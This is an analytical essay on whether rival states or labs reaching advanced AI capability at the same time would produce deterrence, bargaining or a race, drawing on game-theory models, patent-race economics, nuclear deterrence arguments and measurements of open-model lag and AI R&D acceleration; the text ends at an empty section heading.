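# Synchronized AI Capability Gains Among Rivals: Stable Balance or Race?

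## The question and the games used to answer it

Synchronized AI capability gains occur when rival states or companies reach the same level of artificial intelligence at nearly the same time. This can happen by accident, since rivals read the same research and buy similar chips, or by arrangement, through a treaty, a shared project or a deliberate leak. Synchronization matters most for decisive capability, meaning AI that would let a sole owner impose terms on everyone else. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" requires more, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.) Strategists disagree about what two rivals would do if both gained such a capability at once. They might deter each other, as nuclear powers have, or strike a bargain, or each might try to move first.

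In a hypothetical case, North is four months from decisive AI capability and its rival, South, is seven. An outsider, perhaps a country that supplies chips to both, can delay North's shipments and speed up South's so that both get there in the same week. If the outsider does nothing, North will have three months in which no one can refuse its demands. If the outsider acts, neither side gets those three months, but each can see that a few weeks of extra haste would now put it ahead. Whether acting makes the world safer depends on which of these facts influences North and South more.

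Theodore Hall faced something like this choice in 1944, as a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Gusterson (2023) recounts that Hall and a friend, Saville Sax, contacted the Soviet consulate in New York and handed over detailed design information about the plutonium bomb. Hall never admitted a specific act of espionage, but he made clear in statements covered by the Associated Press (*Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*) that he had thought the world would be safer if Moscow had the bomb too. The Nuclear Museum adds that he considered an American monopoly dangerous. The case is good evidence that people act on this reasoning but poor evidence on whether it is right, because another spy, Klaus Fuchs, was independently passing on similar material, and because the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb four years after the United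 States.

### Level, time and knowledge

Rivals can be synchronized in their capability levels, in the timing of their gains, or in what they know about each other, and any one of these can be true without the others.

If North reaches a given level in March and stops to run tests, and South reaches it in June, the two are equal in level from June, but North has had three months in which it could have acted alone. If both reach it in the same week, but South has only enough chips to run a tenth as many copies of its system, their capabilities are still unequal.

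Rivals can be wrong about whether they are level. Two secret programmes may reach the same capability on the same day while each government's spies put the other six months ahead. Or both governments may feel sure that they are level, having read the same public test scores, while one of them keeps a much stronger model to itself. Their shared belief is false, so it isn't knowledge, but it still matters because governments act on what they believe.

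*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection from Perry World House and the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Several of its contributors emphasize how rivals perceive the technology and each other. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), whatever the technology can actually do. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, murky period before AGI, when states misjudge one another, so she thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed makes developers cut corners. By Mueller's reasoning, an outsider who secretly makes North and South equal achieves rather little, because each may still fear that the other is ahead.

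### Two kinds of stability

A balance between rivals has crisis stability when no side gains by striking or launching first, and arms-race stability when no side gains by building more or faster. Both terms come from nuclear strategy, where Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines them more narrowly, in terms of the fear that an adversary will use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Acton regards the two as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened state may fire or put its forces on alert within minutes or days, or build up its arsenal over years. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 falls between these timescales, and Acton traces it partly to the discovery that Washington had studied a first-strike plan the summer before.

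A balance can, however, have one kind of stability without the other. Two powers with undetectable missile submarines are stable in a crisis, because whoever fires first would be hit in return. They may still build weapons rapidly if each expects the other's sonar research to expose its submarines within ten years. If both powers instead have a small, inspected number of missiles in silos at known locations, neither gains by building more, because inspectors would notice and the other side would match it. But in a crisis, each would rather fire than lose its missiles on the ground.

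*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the AGI race that shows something close to this second pattern. In the model, verifying research slows the race during development but adds instability at the "breakout" stage near the end. An outsider who brings North and South to the same level under inspection may therefore make the years of development calmer but the last weeks more dangerous.

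### Wait or rush

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. New Paradigms Forum's *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership* describes strategic stability as "loosely analogous" to a military equilibrium of this kind. The analogy needs care, because an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than they would be under a different set of choices.

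North and South each choose either to wait, which means keeping a careful pace, or to rush. The first number in each cell is North's payoff and the second is South's.

| | South waits | South rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **North waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 (or 8) |
| **North rushes** | 12 (or 8), 0 | 2, 2 |

In the first game, the payoff for rushing while the other side waits is 12. If South waits, North gets 10 by waiting and 12 by rushing. If South rushes, North gets 0 by waiting and 2 by rushing. North does better by rushing either way, and so does South. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to rush, which gives them 2 each when they could have had 10 each by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

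If the 12 is changed to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, North waits when South waits, because it prefers 10 to 8. If South rushes, North still rushes, because it prefers 2 to 0. There are now two equilibria, both waiting and both rushing, and both powers prefer the one where they wait. This game is called the assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used it to explain why states that all want peace may fail to get it, because each cooperates only if it expects the others to.

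Let p be the probability North assigns to South waiting. North's expected payoff is 10p from waiting and 8p + 2(1 − p) from rushing, so it should wait when p exceeds one half. If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 8 to 9, p must exceed two thirds. At 10, North is indifferent even if it is certain that South will wait, and at 12 it should rush whatever the value of p. Jervis held that fear of exploitation, represented by the 0 in the table, drives the problem most strongly. The arithmetic of the assurance game supports this, since raising the 0 to 1 while keeping the payoff for rushing alone at 8 lowers the threshold for p from one half to one third.

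*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for whether two rival countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war. A country that accelerates alone therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger than c and an assurance game when it is smaller. For example, if A = 20, B = 4 and x = 0.25, the gain is 4, and each country expects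 12 when both stay at baseline. A country that accelerates alone expects 13 if c = 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and 11 if c = 5, which makes it an assurance game.

In this model, two countries with even odds of winning everything are level during the race but very unequal after it. Even odds don't narrow the gap between A and B, as joint arrival would. If the outsider could guarantee South nearly everything North had, and North nearly everything South had, A − B would approach zero and even a modest c would produce the assurance game.

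*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, looks instead at the chance q that the winner loses control of its AI. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster if control is lost, a power that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, against zero if nobody builds. Building alone is therefore worse than nobody building once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50 per cent if the two are equally large. However, W and D are leaders' own estimates, and one reader objected that a ruler who expects AI to cure ageing may set W very high.

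Some arguments for restraint get less support from their payoff tables than they seem to. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs to 3 for racing alone or mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still has a higher payoff than restraint if the rival races, and the same payoff if the rival holds back, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case depends on a further claim, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, which seems a more promising argument.

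Repetition is the standard way out of the prisoner's dilemma, because players can punish a defection later. But AGI arrives only once. Abraham and colleagues have the countries invest in repeated rounds until it arrives, which makes the chance of arrival in each round critical. With the figures above and c = 3, accelerating alone has a net gain of 1. If shared restraint pays half a point more than accelerating alone in a round without AGI, restraint is an equilibrium only while the chance of arrival per round stays below one third. Powers a few months from AGI may well be past that point. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is even more pessimistic. In its model, repeated play and preemptive strikes both worsen the competition, and only accumulating shared risks open a way to cooperation.

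The outsider's intervention may also change which game the two powers are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) plots the cost of losing control of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain, against the capability gap between two states. The plot has four regions: one where both states pause, one where both race, one where they play an assurance game called "trust", and one where the leader pauses while the laggard races. Near parity, the region where both race is the largest, because a sprint by either side is most likely to decide the winner when the rivals are level. Level rivals still leave that region if they fear losing control enough. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that states either pause completely or not at all, so the boundaries are rough, but the result counts against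 the hope that closing the gap will calm the rivalry by itself.

### What North and South might do

Deterrence would require each side to still be able to do unacceptable damage to the other after the other had attacked or launched its AI. Both sides would also have to believe this during a crisis, even as new ways of disarming the rival were becoming feasible.

A bargain would require terms that both sides prefer to racing or fighting, including how to divide the technology's benefits. Each side would also need reason to think that the other will keep those terms if the other becomes stronger.

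First-mover defection means breaking a shared pace to reach or use decisive capability before the rival does. It would happen only if moving alone were better than waiting, or if each side feared the other was about to move. The final advance would also have to be too fast or too well hidden for the rival to respond.

Each of these has informed proponents who think it is the likely one. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI will not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability, which favours deterrence. Hunter Ash replies in effect that a state can build a nuclear weapon without using it, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are one act. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him at length in order to rebut him. On bargains, Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two powers can fear the same disaster and still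 disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects military sites.

The policy camps divide along similar lines. The best-developed recent case for parity is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for a verified US–China slowdown. Axios reported in *First look* that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. Those who favour a lead include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the US government, whose 2025 AI Action Plan calls it imperative that America and its allies win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also place Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in this camp, since both have linked a more democratic world to democracies reaching advanced AI first. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the case for a halt most plainly. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want superintelligence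 development prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

These camps overlap more than they used to. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and OpenAI helped shape a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A few analysts belong to none of the three camps. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States focus on surviving whatever comes instead of trying to win or restrict the pace. North and South also may not be running the same race. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI across the economy, not to reach AGI.

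## What counts as decisive, and how close counts as level

North's three months alone matter only if its AI could force others to accept its terms. The highest bar is what Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". Mateusz, who wrote a critique of AI racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that people who want America to win seldom use the term but mean much the same thing. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz adds that such AI could be possible in principle without the United States being able to build it soon enough to justify the investment.

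An ordinary military edge is far from decisive. The United States was stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq by every measure, and in Mateusz's view it failed in all three. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, with stone-age technology, have violently resisted every attempt at contact. That example is weaker evidence, because industrial countries have had little to gain there and have been unwilling to do what conquest would take.

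A market lead is weaker still, and the company that holds it may not have the best AI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's developer interface had handled at the end of March, but it gave Fireworks no power to dictate terms to OpenAI.

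### A lead that feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), uses its title term for an economic lead that feeds its own growth until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. The term describes a capacity to dominate, whatever the leader intends to do with it. Such a lead could follow from a decisive strategic advantage, but it could also grow from a modest head start.

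Sytsma models a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, how widely their economies deploy it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. Each gap can widen the others. Wide deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology, better technology makes more uses worthwhile, and the extra income pays for more chips and data centres. But knowledge also spreads to the follower, markets become saturated, and rivals build their own data centres, all of which limit the gaps.

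When hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the lead grows. If x is the leader's advantage in technology and z its advantage in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale, then once the initial head start has ended:

- rate of change of x = βz − ax
- rate of change of z = ρx − bz

β measures how strongly deployment improves technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology expands deployment. The technology and deployment gaps would close on their own at rates a and b. If both rates are positive, the blocs converge when ab is larger than βρ and diverge when it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both gaps would close quickly on their own (a = b = 0.2), but the feedback is very strong (β = ρ = 0.9). Since βρ is 0.81 and ab is only 0.04, the lead grows, even though AI is not directly improving itself. If AI does improve itself, so that a technology gap widens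 without help from deployment, a is negative and the blocs always diverge.

A hardware shortage changes the condition for convergence, because the leader can't deploy more AI than its chips will run. If c is the rate at which the hardware gap closes and μ is the strength of reinvestment, the blocs converge when a(c − μ) is larger than βμ. Sytsma's "stable gap" illustration has a = b = c = 0.15, β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. The lead in this example shrinks under a shortage, since 0.015 exceeds 0.01, but would keep growing with plentiful hardware, since 0.08 exceeds 0.0225. The gap can still widen under a shortage if the leader can buy chips fast enough with its income, as in the illustration with very strong feedback, where μ is 0.1 and c is 0.2.

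Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. About a fifth of the runs converged regardless of the head start, and a longer head start mainly made divergence more extreme. Where investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a 24-month one. In this model, a small initial gap doesn't keep rivals close if the feedback is strong enough.

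The four-fifths of runs that diverged are not a forecast, because that share depends partly on the range Sytsma chose for the technology feedback. Sytsma drew values evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and every positive value produces divergence, so about 62 per cent of the runs were bound to diverge whatever the other assumptions. The upper limit of 0.5 is partly guesswork. It rests on an estimate that automated research would shorten the doubling time of AI software progress from six months to one or two, and on assumptions that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Sytsma also notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would generally become very large but finite instead of growing endlessly.

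Even with self-improving AI, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, far longer than North's three months. The chance to prevent such a gap passes much sooner. Sytsma had the follower step in once the leader's income was five times the follower's, restricting the leader's chips and its ability to turn income into hardware. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent with it. An outsider who wants North and South to stay level would need to act well before the economic gap became obvious.

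### Decisive against a nuclear-armed state

A leader with a hundred times its rival's income might still be unable to dictate terms if the rival has nuclear weapons, even though a tenth of the leader's income would buy hardware each year worth ten times the rival's entire output. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion, and America has not persuaded it to give up its weapons programme despite having thousands more warheads.

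Fearon's argument starts from the fact that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape such retaliation, an attacker would need either a first strike that removed almost every weapon or an almost perfect defence. For the first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time, and thousands of components would have to work in an operation nobody could realistically test. The defender could add decoys, move submarines into large lakes or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

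Even a defence that stops almost every warhead can let some through. Suppose South has 200 warheads and North has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. North should expect two to get through, and has only about a 13 per cent chance of stopping them all. If its chance of stopping each one is 99.9 per cent, there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

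But the failures might not be independent. A single flaw in South's command network could disable every weapon at once, and a very capable AI might find it. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary, so North would still have to attack physically or overthrow South's government. He adds that South can isolate its systems from outside networks and use printed code tables. He admits he has no good answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the leaders or others in the chain of command. But he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world, and he objects that if we assume AI can do anything imaginable, there is no policy left to discuss.

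Time is a harder problem for Fearon's argument, because decoys, new submarines and isolated networks take years to build, and the defender may not have that long if AI progress becomes very fast. He concedes that delays could matter for conventional missile forces. The same seems true of nuclear forces, although South could start strengthening its second-strike capability (its assured ability to retaliate) long before North's AI was ready.

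Whether a lead is decisive also depends on what the stronger side demands. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which strength and skill decide, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A ruler whose survival is at stake will accept a very high risk. The same ruler might give way over a trade rule or a strip of marginal territory, so AI that could never bring down a nuclear-armed government might still help its owner win substantial concessions.

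Fearon's argument is the stronger one as long as the defender has time to respond. If he is right, rivals could race for a decisive capability that doesn't exist. Mateusz thinks they might then end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons on both sides. He also notes that AI could do catastrophic harm without reliably giving either side control.

### Turning months into ratios

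Strategists usually state the capability gap in months, but the same number of months can be a trivial or enormous gap depending on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every d months and South follows North's path L months behind, North has completed L/d more doublings, so North's capability is 2^(L/d) times South's.

| Doubling time | One-month lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
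|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| Half a month | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, by the length of task they can complete. The open models were about 4.4 months behind, and the task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, the closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8).

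Two rivals count as level when the gap between them is too small for either to exploit before the other can respond. The formula can convert that gap into a lag in time. If North would need twice South's capability to exploit its lead, the lag must stay below one doubling time, which is a year when d is 12 months and about two weeks when d is half a month. At the faster pace, even if the outsider got both powers to the same level within a week of each other, the leader could still be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival.

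This is why a small lag in months can become a large gap in capability when AI speeds up AI research. Suppose capability doubles every six months until it reaches a threshold, and every month after that because the AI is now doing much of the research. South is three months behind. When North crosses the threshold, it is 1.4 times as capable as South. By the time South crosses three months later, North has doubled three more times and is eight times as capable. Measuring only the lag would miss this change, because South is still three months behind.

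Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If the easy improvements run out and the doubling time rises from six months to twelve, a three-month lag shrinks from a ratio of 1.4 to 1.2. Diffusion shortens the lag itself, as South copies North's methods, hires its researchers or uses its published models. In one of Sytsma's examples, diffusion closes a technology gap at a rate of 0.14 a year, which halves it in about five years, too slow to help South in a three-month sprint. Open models have been catching up much faster. Mozilla estimates that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would draw level in about eleven months.

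### The gap and the pace in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. Earlier flagship models were also between two and six months behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95. According to Mozilla, the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months.

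These figures are only a rough guide to the distance between America and China. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so the Chinese leader was well ahead of it. The index scores also don't give a ratio of capability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337, but that doesn't make Claude 9 per cent more capable, just as 22 degrees Celsius isn't 10 per cent hotter than 20.

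The fullest evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

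METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends mostly on the compounding, and one measured doubling of pace can't show whether another will follow. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and research depends on much else.

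METR assessed the acceleration only at Anthropic. If other companies have not sped up as much, parity becomes harder to keep. Suppose two rivals each double their capability every six months, and one is three months behind. The leader is then 1.4 times as capable. If the leader alone starts doubling every three months, that ratio grows to 2.8 after six months and 5.7 after a year. An outsider who had once brought them level would have to keep intervening to maintain parity.

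### What public models leave out

All the measures of the open-weight lag rely on models that companies have chosen to release. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that unreleased models also affect estimates of the pace of progress. Anthropic's public models could be explained by a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that explanation no longer fits once its internal models are included. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. Such a difference in compute between two powers with identical models would be even harder to detect if some of the compute were covert.

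Two rivals that both nearly complete an old test will look level, even when a harder test would separate them. Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge all past models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

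The true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. Private American models would make it larger, but a Chinese company could also be holding back a stronger model. Companies also have a reason to withhold information from rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

News of important changes can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 113 days later. That delay is longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured lag in December, which was 93 days.

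## Safety and effort when rivals are level

The gap between North and South matters long before either has decisive capability, because it affects how hard each side works and how much safety it will give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to calculate the effect on safety.

### How much safety a lead allows

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

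Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. This means the leader can set safety as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being undercut.

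If the leader's lead (Δ) is 0.3 and enmity (e) is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the same lead allows complete safety.

If two teams are level (Δ = 0), neither takes any safety precautions whenever enmity is above zero. If both started at a safety level of 0.8, either could win for certain by dropping to 0.79. The other would then drop to 0.78, and so on until both reached zero. This result is extreme partly because the smallest difference in score decides the winner. If luck also played a part, the last small cut in safety would gain a team much less.

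Adding teams narrows the average gap between the leading two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

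### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. They let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so a larger µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is:

- zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- 33 per cent if each knows only its own
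- 42 per cent if both know both.

If a team doesn't know how far ahead of or behind its rival it is, cutting precautions slightly raises its chance of winning, but also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At these values, it chooses complete safety. Learning the gap can't make it any safer, but it will cut its precautions if the gap is small.

More secrecy isn't always safer. If e and µ are both 0.5, the three risks are 50, 78 and 67 per cent, so two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Still, if an outsider makes North and South level and then lets each inspect the other, it creates the most dangerous situation in the model.

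The model's assumptions limit how far this applies. It has exactly one winner, so it doesn't cover two rivals who are certain to arrive together. If both were sure to get the technology, neither could win by taking fewer precautions than the other. The teams also choose only once, so they can't respond when a rival cuts its safety. Lost speed is the only drawback of safety in the model, although a state might also want precautions because an unreliable AI would be useless to its own army.

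### Effort in patent races

Armstrong and colleagues hold each team's capability fixed and let the team choose how safely to work. Economists who study patent races instead let firms choose their effort, and usually assume that working faster costs more but isn't dangerous.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that need to complete a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It sees its rival's choice only afterwards. When the firms are level and close enough to the end, both take two steps per period. A firm one step behind sometimes takes two steps and sometimes quits. A firm two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

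For example, suppose the patent is worth 20, and taking one step in a period costs 1 while taking two costs 3. If the firms are level with six steps left, both take two steps per period for three periods. Each spends 9 for an even chance of winning 20, which leaves an expected profit of 1. A firm whose rival has quit would take six periods, twice as long, but would spend only 6 and make a profit of 14.

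These numbers support part of the case for a clear lead, since a leader whose rival has given up has no reason to rush. But the laggard gives up because it loses nothing by quitting. South would be much less willing to quit if it expected to lose its independence when North won.

In other models, laggards don't quit so abruptly. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports much the same result for a two-stage race, in which both firms work harder if the follower catches up. All these models predict that effort peaks at or near parity, but they differ on whether a leader relaxes.

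In laboratory experiments, people have followed these predictions only loosely. Zizzo tested the Harris and Vickers model in *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) and found limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap in the way the theory predicted.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, got clearer results by varying how much participants earned when they were level. They paired 86 people, mostly students in Zurich, who could pay for a chance to move up one technological step. A 20 per cent chance cost 24 points and a 40 per cent chance cost 96. The player ahead earned 200 points a round and the player behind earned nothing. Level players earned 100 each in one version of the game and nothing in the other.

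When being level paid nothing, players who were level invested about 35 per cent more in long games and 28 per cent more in short ones. Players who were behind invested 20 per cent less in long games and 42 per cent less in short ones, because drawing level was no longer worth much. In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds. The share of time that pairs spent level was about 10 percentage points lower when being level paid nothing than when it paid 100.

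So rivals try harder to get ahead when being level earns them little. An outsider might get North and South to race less hard by making it more rewarding to stay level, for instance by giving each a share of the other's technology. This evidence comes from games that students played for modest sums, and no player could cause a disaster.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with an enmity of 1 doesn't mind a disaster any more than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be many times worse than defeat. The four regions of their plot come from a model with four variables:

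- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, in units of a safe victory. If C = 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

If both states choose the same pace, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, but only if the state that races wins. Against a rival that pauses, the racing state's extra speed is equivalent to 0.15 of capability.

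With σ = 0.1 and W = 1, two level states have even odds if they make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), against 0.5 for pausing together. If C is below 1.6, racing alone is worth more, and each state races whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call "preemption". If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they play the assurance game. Above 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races ("safe harmony"). The outcome where only the leader pauses ("subversion") can occur only when one state is ahead.

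Racing changes the odds most near parity. A leader with Δ = 0.3 wins 95 per cent of the time at equal pace, and still wins 82 per cent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. It has little to fear from pausing. Applying the formulas to three gaps gives the following outcomes:

| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 6 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | Both race | Assurance game | Assurance game | Both pause |
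| 79% | Both race | Both race | Both pause | Both pause |
| 95% | Leader pauses, laggard races | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause | Both pause |

A small lead can be worse than none. When C = 2.5, level states can pause together if they trust each other. If the leader has a 79 per cent chance of winning, the laggard expects to lose a contest at equal pace, so it races even if the leader pauses. The leader's advantage is too small for it to ignore this, so it races too. An outsider who tries to make North and South level and narrowly fails might do more harm than one who never intervenes.

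A large lead is safer. When the leader's chance is 95 per cent and only the laggard races, the laggard wins 18 per cent of the time and the overall risk of catastrophe is 2.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race. At C = 6, level states still need trust to pause, but with either lead in the table both states pause without it. Once C exceeds 8.9, both pause whatever the gap.

Smaller stakes and greater uncertainty both make it easier for level rivals to avoid racing. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold below which racing is certain drops from 1.6 to 0.8, and the threshold above which both states pause unconditionally is 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 while W stays at 1 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then changes the odds less.

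Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly see losing control as very harmful. They cite public letters from experts, new government AI safety institutes, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but it can't show whether C is nearer 1 or 10. C depends on how a government compares a catastrophe with a rival's victory, and a government can fear both intensely.

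### When rivals can respond

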